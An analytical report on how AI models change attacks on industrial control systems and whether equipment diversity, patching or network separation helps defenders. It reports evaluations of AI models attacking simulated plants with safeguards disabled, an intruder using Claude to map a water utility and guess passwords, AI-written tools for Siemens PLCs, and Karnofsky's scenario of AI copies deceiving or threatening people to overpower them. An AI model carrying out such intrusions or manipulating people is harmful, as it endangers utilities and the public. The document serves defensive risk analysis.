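The security firm Irregular tested a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on real software, including widely used software and mobile systems. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found and exploited several unknown flaws that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed, and that its successful runs cost much less. These targets have much in common with the inside of a PLC, but researchers have studied them far more, so the result may not fully apply to PLCs.

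Tests on industrial networks are rarer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has built a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on its simulations, describes a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It also reports that progress rose steadily each time the computing budget was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off, so an attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by spending more.

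In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the failure was little evidence of its industrial skill, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started inside them. Completing the attack on one industrial network also doesn't show how much work a second, different one would take.

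The consulting firm Booz Allen came closer to testing unfamiliar equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated laboratory. They moved physical equipment, found other routes when blocked, and got from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The intruders who cut the power in Ukraine in 2015 took about five months to get from office computers to the control systems. But they had to avoid being noticed by staff at three companies, and the models didn't have to, so the difference in skill is much smaller than the difference in time. Still, if these systems were new to the models, Booz Allen's result is the best public evidence that unfamiliarity alone doesn't delay them for long.

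AISI's most recent result, reported on 1 December 2026, concerns an office network. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical cost.

| Test | Model | Session time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One WAGO controller, final stage, with an expert | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 hours | $536 |
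| Zero Energy, median run, without help | GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy, median run, without help | GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Between the two Astra versions, both the time and the cost fell by about 60 percent. If the cost of adapting controller exploits fell at the same rate, one new version of the model would cut the fees for 50 from $27,000 to about $10,500. This is only an illustration, since the tasks are quite different: a PLC on a desk can break on the first failed attempt, whereas attempts in a simulated office can fail any number of times without damage.

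Zero Energy had automatic security software, but nobody was watching for intruders. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave them an easier start than AISI had intended. The network also had none of what Zorz calls "legacy clutter", which most plants have plenty of. Old, unpatched Windows machines would usually be easier to break into than anything in Zero Energy. Oddly configured ones might confuse a model, or stop working when it probes them, which may prompt someone to investigate.

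These office results also matter to plants. Renault and Norsk Hydro lost production through attacks on the Windows and login systems that all their sites used, and AI models are now very good at attacking those systems. An attacker using AI may therefore be able to stop factories without learning how any of their controllers work.

Many attackers won't have the newest models with the safeguards off. But anyone can run an open model on their own computers, where its developer can't cut them off. AISI estimated in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, criminals could be using an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027.

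### AI-written tools for Siemens controllers

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 19 August 2026) describes attackers who were already using AI against industrial equipment. It covers five series of controllers, old and current. The attackers used internet scanning services to look for exposed controllers, and used AI to write tools that they disguised as ordinary monitoring software.

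The agencies observed attackers reading data from controllers and writing to some, possibly to test their tools or to prepare for a later attack. The agencies think the aim was to learn about particular facilities and cause disruption later, but in their advisory they report no plant that had stopped or suffered damage. Greig (2026) points out in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that they also do not name the attackers. The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" such tools require, but give no figure for the saving.

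Popular products are probably the easiest for AI to attack, because models learn from public text and code. There is a great deal of both about Siemens controllers, including manuals, training courses and engineers' forum questions. The attackers also built their tools around a free software library that already handled communication with the controllers, so the AI only had to write the code around it. A competent human programmer could have used the same library to write something similar.

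AI therefore reduces platform cost most for the platforms that run the most plants. In the earlier example, most attackers would have stopped after the one controller that ran 400 of the 1,000 plants. Cheaper tools for popular equipment would at first make attackers even more likely to stop there, leaving owners of rare controllers relatively safer. That advantage lasts only if good information about the rare equipment is hard to get. A model that was not trained on information about a controller can still read its manual in a minute or two if the maker has put it online.

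Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security-testing company Frenos, told Greig that because of AI the barrier is now time rather than expertise, and that "time is getting shorter". He also said that the reconnaissance is the first half of an attack and that the second half takes little effort. That may be true of locking operators out, but it doesn't fit the 2017 attack on the Saudi refinery, where intruders who had prepared for more than a year still shut the plant down by mistake.

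### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations using Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. One was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines that intrusion, using more than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack tools, that Gambit Security recovered.

The intruder was collecting data and had shown no interest in industrial equipment. After getting into the utility's office network in January, they asked Claude to map it. Claude identified a server that passed data between the office and the industrial systems, and classified it as an important target. Claude then read the supplier's documentation, chose the login page as the most promising way in, and tried a long list of default and likely passwords, none of which worked. Dragos found no evidence that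 the intruder reached the control system.

AI clearly saved work here. Claude wrote the main attack program, 17,000 lines in 49 modules, and revised it during the intrusion as parts failed. A separate tool for managing the infected computers went from a basic version to a finished one in two days. Dragos estimates that the programming took hours instead of days or weeks, and that Claude picked out the industrial server within hours of getting access. The techniques were all publicly known, though, and Dragos concludes that current models offer attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial equipment.

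Claude easily handled an unfamiliar product by looking up the manual, but it couldn't look up the password. So AI removed almost all the work of learning the platform but failed at the work specific to the site. At the Polish wind farms, too, the mix of equipment didn't protect the operator PCs, but an unusual password protected some of them.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that few attackers have ever known enough about machinery to sabotage it, and that in Monterrey an AI model began to supply that knowledge. It compares two attacks on Israeli targets to show the difference such knowledge makes. In one, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed a food producer's compressors, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The other was ZionSiphon, malware for water and desalination plants. It could spread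 by USB stick, but its makers had not finished the sabotage code, and a mistake in its check for targets made it delete itself.

The comparison is good, but the Monterrey case doesn't quite support the conclusion. Claude recognised that a server led to industrial equipment, which takes much less knowledge than ruining a compressor, and it didn't show that it knew what to do once it reached the equipment. However, the general engineering is in textbooks that models are trained on. Anyone with a current model could probably have corrected the mistake that made ZionSiphon delete itself, so AI may raise the success rate of clumsy attackers more than that of the best ones.

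The formula covers only people who have already decided to attack plants, but Monterrey suggests that AI could also increase their number. If AI shows ordinary data thieves that they are one password away from a waterworks, more people will try to attack one, even if each attempt takes as much effort as before.

### Many copies at work

Forescout's main argument for taking the experiment seriously is that, although people can also divide up such work, AI could make each additional related target much cheaper to attack. An attacker who wants a second expert has to find, pay and trust one, but running a second copy of a model requires paying only for computing time.

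Copies of an AI model can most easily divide up work that consists of reading and writing. Fifty copies can study 50 manuals, or adapt one tool for 50 controllers, in about the time one copy needs for one. Stolen project files may matter more, since they can spare an attacker much of the slow work of matching a controller's numbers to real equipment. If an engineer needs 40 hours to understand each plant's files, stolen files from 100 plants would take one person about two years, while 100 copies of a capable model might get through them in an afternoon.

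This would reduce the work needed at each site, so it would help precise sabotage much more than making exploits easier to develop. In the earlier example, each plant took 500 hours to attack, which came to about 250 years of work in total. If half of those hours were spent on reading that copies of an AI could do in parallel, attackers would save 250,000 hours, far more than the 10,000 it took to master all 50 platforms.

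In a related test, Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets, including the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three of the ten produced a successful plan in about 90 percent of attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered among the most advanced did so in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The best foreign open model succeeded in 36.2 percent of attempts and the best American open model in 5.2 percent.

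With 2,520 attempts at complete plans, the differences between models are unlikely to be chance. But Frenos didn't name the models, so it is hard to tell what separates the good ones from the rest, and some of the weaker results may be due to refusals. The models also only planned attacks, and nobody checked the plans against a running plant, so the 90 percent is better read as a measure of skill at a paper exercise than as a rate of successful sabotage.

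Copies of one model are themselves a monoculture. If the model misreads a certain kind of firmware, all 50 copies will probably misread it, and adding more won't help. Knight and Leveson's students made related mistakes even though they worked separately, and copies of one model have far more in common than the students did. An attacker could reduce the problem by mixing several models, for the same reason a defender might mix controllers.

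In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. On that view, there would be so many AIs that they wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to overpower them. A workforce of that size could easily study 50 platforms, or even 5,000. But some of the work of attacking plants isn't limited by labour.

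### Work that more copies don't speed up

The expert in Forescout's experiment is the most obvious bottleneck. If each of 50 adaptations takes a model 8.5 hours and an expert 20, then 50 copies of the model could finish their share in 8.5 hours, but a lone expert would need 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. Only a model that needs less help would shorten that. The unaided runs on Zero Energy suggest that this bottleneck is disappearing for office networks, and it may disappear for controllers as well.

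Hardware is a harder limit to overcome. Two copies of the AI can't safely test different things on one controller at the same time, and a test that goes wrong may wreck it. An attacker who has the firmware can replace some of these tests with software that imitates the device, but the imitation may behave differently in a detail that matters. The attacker could also practise on victims. That may be good enough for crude disruption, because a failed test still damages the plant, but it is a bad idea for precise sabotage, because the owner of a wrecked controller will know that something is wrong.

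To attack an isolated machine, someone still has to visit it, or something such as a contractor's laptop has to carry the attack in, however many copies of the AI are running. Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by saying they could pay, deceive or threaten people into helping. That might work for a few important sites. Reaching thousands of machine tools in small workshops would take thousands of visits, and each helper could fail, talk or go to the police.

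An attacker who wants to sabotage a process unseen also has to wait to see how it runs. If a reservoir fills once a day, the attacker can observe only one cycle a day, and can see how a plant runs in a hard frost only when there is one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn from experience. They are writing about useful applications, but the argument fits sabotage at least as well, because a saboteur can't experiment openly. An attacker could learn faster by making changes and watching the results, but Sabin notes that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack may disrupt them.

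Waiting is little obstacle to an AI, however. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience". A human team that studies one plant at a time, for six months each, needs 50 years for 100 plants. Copies of an AI could study all 100 at once and finish in six months. Each plant would still take about as long, but the total time would no longer grow with the number of plants. That growth made the need to study each plant separately a good defence against a mass attack.

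An attacker who watches many plants is more likely to be discovered. Suppose the staff at each plant have a 2 percent chance every month of noticing the intruder and warning everyone else. An attacker who watches one plant for six months then has an 89 percent chance of staying hidden. If the attacker watches 100 plants for those six months, the chance falls to about 1 in 180,000. If the monthly chance of being noticed is only 0.1 percent, the attacker has a 55 percent chance of staying hidden at all 100 plants. Small waterworks that don't know they have a modem are probably closer to 0.1 percent.

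## Does variety also slow the defenders?

The owner of a mixed plant has to maintain every platform, while an attacker can skip any that looks like too much trouble. Suppose a company has 100 controllers, each maker issues four patches a year, and each patch takes 40 hours to test and an hour per controller to install. If all the controllers are the same, patching takes 560 hours a year. With ten platforms of ten controllers each, it takes 2,000 hours. The difference is all testing, since installation takes 400 hours in both cases. Many owners avoid this work by not patching, which leaves old flaws in place.

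Variety also increases the number of spare parts a company needs. If each of the 100 controllers has a 5 percent chance of failing before a replacement can arrive, and all are identical, ten spares are enough 99 percent of the time. If the controllers are split evenly among ten platforms, the company needs three spares for each platform, or 30 in total, for the same protection. After an attack that destroys every controller of one kind, however, the uniform company has ten spares to replace 100 controllers, while the mixed one has three to replace ten.

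### Incomplete lists and scarce experts

Only 21 percent of the 603 infrastructure managers in a Honeywell survey said they had a complete inventory of their equipment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your security program knows about the firewall*, reports that 42 percent of the organisations with good inventories were running again within six hours of their most serious incident, against 25 percent of those with weaker ones. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the weaker group had only 91 members. But organisations that keep good inventories probably do other things well too, which could also explain their faster recovery.

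Old equipment makes the list of devices harder to compile. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* that 52 percent of the more than 1,600 managers in a Palo Alto Networks survey said legacy equipment made it hard to see what is on their networks. Honeywell and Palo Alto Networks both sell products that address these problems.

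A mixed plant also needs somebody who knows each platform, and for an old platform that may be a single engineer close to retirement. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, surveyed 696 industrial security staff in 2026. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 68 percent said losing one or two experienced people would delay their response to an attack or put operations at severe risk. SANS didn't ask how much of this dependence came from having many kinds of equipment.

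### How long recovery takes

The previous year's SANS survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), gives the fullest breakdown of recovery times. It had 330 respondents, and 22 percent of them reported an incident, so the percentages below describe only about 70 organisations.

| Time from containing the attack to full recovery | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Up to a day | 37% |
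| 2 to 7 days | 22% |
| 8 to 30 days | 14% |
| 1 to 3 months | 13% |
| Longer | 7% |
| Unknown | 8% |

Ransomware victims did worse in 2026. Hinton (2026) reports in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the site or system was down for eight to 30 days in 31 percent of ransomware incidents, and for one to three months in another 11 percent. The longest reported shutdown lasted a year, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*.

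An office can wipe a PC and put it back to work the same day. In a plant, the SANS Institute explains, engineers first have to check the state of each device and the process, and agree the restart with the people responsible for safety. A mixed plant probably takes longer to recover than a uniform one, because each platform needs its own engineering software, a saved copy of its program and someone who can use both. How much longer is uncertain, because there seem to be no published figures comparing the two.

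Preparation may matter more than variety. The Polish heat and power plant that lost its Siemens controllers in December 2025 had backups of their programs and kept supplying heat to its customers. About two-thirds of respondents to Christopher's survey had backups or similar arrangements for their industrial systems, but only a third had tested or simulated a recovery.

### When the fix is the fault

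When machines all run the same software, one update from one supplier can correct a flaw in all of them. A working file from CrowdStrike would have spread as fast as the faulty one did. Controllers rarely update themselves, so a plant with identical controllers would take much longer to patch them, but its engineers would have only one patch to test.

In November 2026 a run of outages drew attention to the danger of patching in a hurry. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to install the patches. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that an internal network at the US National Security Agency went down on 17 November. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had failed to come back up after this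 patching, but the agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance.

The other outages are weaker evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks also linked outages to fixes for flaws AI had found, but JPMorgan Chase publicly described its own trouble only as a software bug. Microsoft traced its failure to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI wasn't the cause. All of these outages affected office or data-centre systems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports that former security officials drew the general lesson that pressure to patch quickly raises the risk of downtime. That lesson should apply at least as strongly to plants, which are harder to restart.

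A company with 100 identical controllers can limit this risk by patching five, waiting a week and then patching the rest. During that week it runs two versions, which gives it some of the benefit of variety for very little money. The other 95 controllers stay vulnerable while they wait, which is acceptable unless attackers are already using the flaw.

### Diversity that somebody designed

Engineers who build in diversity on purpose give two different systems the same job and make sure either can do it alone. In most plants, the variety accumulated without anyone planning for one machine to take over from another.

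Nuclear regulators have required variety in safety equipment for decades. In February 1983 the Salem plant in New Jersey twice failed to shut down automatically, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. Both times, two circuit breakers of the same design stuck, even though the second was a backup for the first. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The following year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required owners of pressurised-water reactors, the type at Salem, to install a separate system that starts the emergency feedwater and stops the turbine if the normal shutdown fails. This system must differ from the normal one at every stage from the sensor output to the device that finally acts. The two may still share sensors, so the rule doesn't remove every common cause of failure.

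At Sizewell B in England, the main protection system runs on computers, while a second system uses magnetic logic elements and has no software, so a software flaw can't disable both. The designers mainly had accidents in mind, but the arrangement also protects against attackers.

The American commission extended the idea to digital systems in 1993. Applicants had to assume that a software fault could disable a whole protection system and, if that would leave the reactor unsafe, provide a different means of doing the job. They also had to give operators independent manual controls. In 2023 the commission agreed to consider other solutions if an applicant could justify them with a risk analysis. A second system costs money to license, test and maintain for as long as the reactor runs, and most factories would struggle to justify that expense for ordinary production.

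### Two different PLCs for one reactor

Dai, Leeke and colleagues at the University of Warwick and in Shenzhen tested a cheaper arrangement on a simulated chemical reactor (*A Heterogeneous Redundant Architecture for Industrial Control System Security*). Two different PLCs receive the same sensor readings, and each calculates what the valves should do. A simple hardware switch passes on the commands of one of them.

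The team tried two ways of operating the switch. It can let commands through only when both PLCs agree, and otherwise leave the valves as they are. Or a machine-learning program, trained on normal operation, can judge which PLC is behaving less strangely and select that one. The researchers simulated 59 combinations of attacks and process disturbances, three times each, and counted a run as safe if the reactor's pressure stayed below 3,000 kilopascals. Adding up their results for the different types of attack gives these totals:

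| Arrangement | Safe runs out of 177, one PLC attacked | Safe runs out of 177, two PLCs attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One PLC | 129 | – |
| Two PLCs that must agree | 135 | – |
| Two PLCs with the best selection program | 176 | – |
| Three PLCs, any two of which must agree | 176 | 131 |
| Three PLCs with the same selection program | – | 175 |

Requiring two PLCs to agree hardly helped, because an attacker who makes them disagree freezes the valves. This setup did worse than a single PLC in attacks that changed the controller's targets. Two PLCs with a good selection program did as well as a voting system, which needs three. If an attacker might take over two PLCs at once, the selection program needs three PLCs and a voting system needs five.

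Dai and colleagues count only the additional PLCs as extra cost, leaving out the second version of the control program, the selection program and the upkeep of both. They suggest saving money by keeping the old PLC in use when a plant buys a new one, since some flaws exist only in the newer generation. Legacy equipment would then be a deliberate source of diversity, though the old PLC would still have its own unpatched flaws.

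The results depend heavily on the selection program. The team tried six, and with two PLCs the worst kept the reactor safe in only 143 runs. In the simulation, the attack reaches only one PLC, or two out of three. An intruder on an engineering workstation that programs every PLC might reach them all, and the selection program adds another computer to protect.

### Control and safety in one box

Some suppliers are moving in the opposite direction and selling products that combine ordinary control with the safety system. The attraction, as with other standardisation, is having less equipment to buy and look after.

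Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb (2022), in *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security*, argue that a safety system should not share its power supply, cabling, sensors, actuators, processor or memory with the ordinary control system. If the two share a processor, a fault in the control software could lock up the computer or overwrite memory that the safety software needs. Donnelly and colleagues also object to using the same technology in two supposedly separate safety systems, because one flaw could disable both. For some very dangerous processes, such as high-pressure pipes, owners can buy safety systems that contain no software.

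The case for keeping control and safety functions in separate products rests mostly on engineering principles and historical comparisons, including Roman aqueducts, rather than on failure rates of combined products. Suppliers can also separate the functions inside one product. Still, the intruders at the Saudi refinery in 2017 were exposed by their separate attack on the safety controllers, which a combined product could have made unnecessary.

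### What AI does for the owner

AI can take over much of the reading that makes a mixed plant expensive to defend. Forescout recommends using it to search firmware for likely flaws, analyse suppliers' warnings and write rules for detecting attacks, with human experts checking anything that affects safety. Claude may have found an unknown flaw during the WAGO experiment, which suggests the firmware work is realistic. But false leads like those in the experiment would waste a defender's time too, and an owner can't risk ruining a controller that is running a plant.

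Defenders also need to check the warnings. Dragos found that a quarter of those issued in 2025 gave the wrong severity score, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. An AI model could probably set better priorities than those based on the published scores, but it would need a good inventory of the plant's controllers and what they do.

AI can also propose fixes, at least when it has the source code. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software and correctly patched 43. Models have improved a great deal since then. But plant owners seldom have the source code of their controllers, and they could lose the supplier's support or a safety approval if they changed the firmware themselves, so they usually have to wait for the supplier.

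Dragos also found that 26 percent of the 2025 warnings came without a patch from the supplier, and that the median time from disclosure of a flaw to a public exploit was 24 days. Plants that seldom shut down can't install a patch that soon, however quickly AI writes it. For them, AI's detection rules and advice on blocking access may be more useful than its patches.

Few owners have made much progress with any of this. A third of the organisations in the 2026 SANS survey were using AI or other automation to make up for staff shortages. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) describes a survey that the company, which sells industrial security products, helped to sponsor. The two surveys may well have defined AI use differently.

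Forescout also warns that defence against automated attacks may be too slow if people must approve every action. It advises owners to decide beforehand which actions a machine may take without approval and how to reverse them. Cutting the link between the office and the plant is a reasonable action to automate if the plant can run without that link, but stopping a controller usually isn't.

### The choices for owners and governments

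| Policy | Who argues for it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise and patch | Aucsmith; Schneier in part | one flaw or bad patch can affect every plant |
| Buy from several suppliers | Geer and colleagues; Rosenzweig for government agencies | more testing, skills and spares |
| Separate networks | NIST; Forescout | firewalls, upkeep and less convenient remote access |
| Keep manual controls | SANS; US nuclear regulators | trained staff, drills and lower output |

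Standardising makes sense for a company that will actually install the patches. For one that won't, it produces a legacy monoculture in twenty years.

Buying from several suppliers also protects against losing one of them for any reason. In a SANS survey, 58 percent of respondents said they would have to stop within a year if their organisation's main automation supplier disappeared. Hinton reports that changing supplier would take one to three years for 42 percent and three to five for another 28 percent, so a government that wants more variety would get it slowly. Rosenzweig, who has had clients with an interest in such decisions, recommends variety for US agencies' office software but thinks most companies can accept the risk of uniformity.

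Separating networks protects both uniform and mixed plants, and owners don't have to replace their controllers. The SANS Institute, on a page that also promotes its courses, says that similar intrusions were slower and easier to manage on well-structured networks. But owners seldom finish the work. Forescout found that only 13 percent of industrial network segments were fully isolated (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). For most owners, separating networks is probably still the best way to spend additional money.

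Manual controls help regardless of what the attacker has done to the computers, provided the staff can use them. Only 15 percent of the SANS respondents said their critical operations could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 percent didn't know. In a smaller SANS survey of senior security managers, everyone who answered expected production to continue if the office systems failed, though losing those systems is less serious than losing central control. Only 58 percent of these managers' drill programmes require participation from the plant managers and frontline operators who would have to keep production going.
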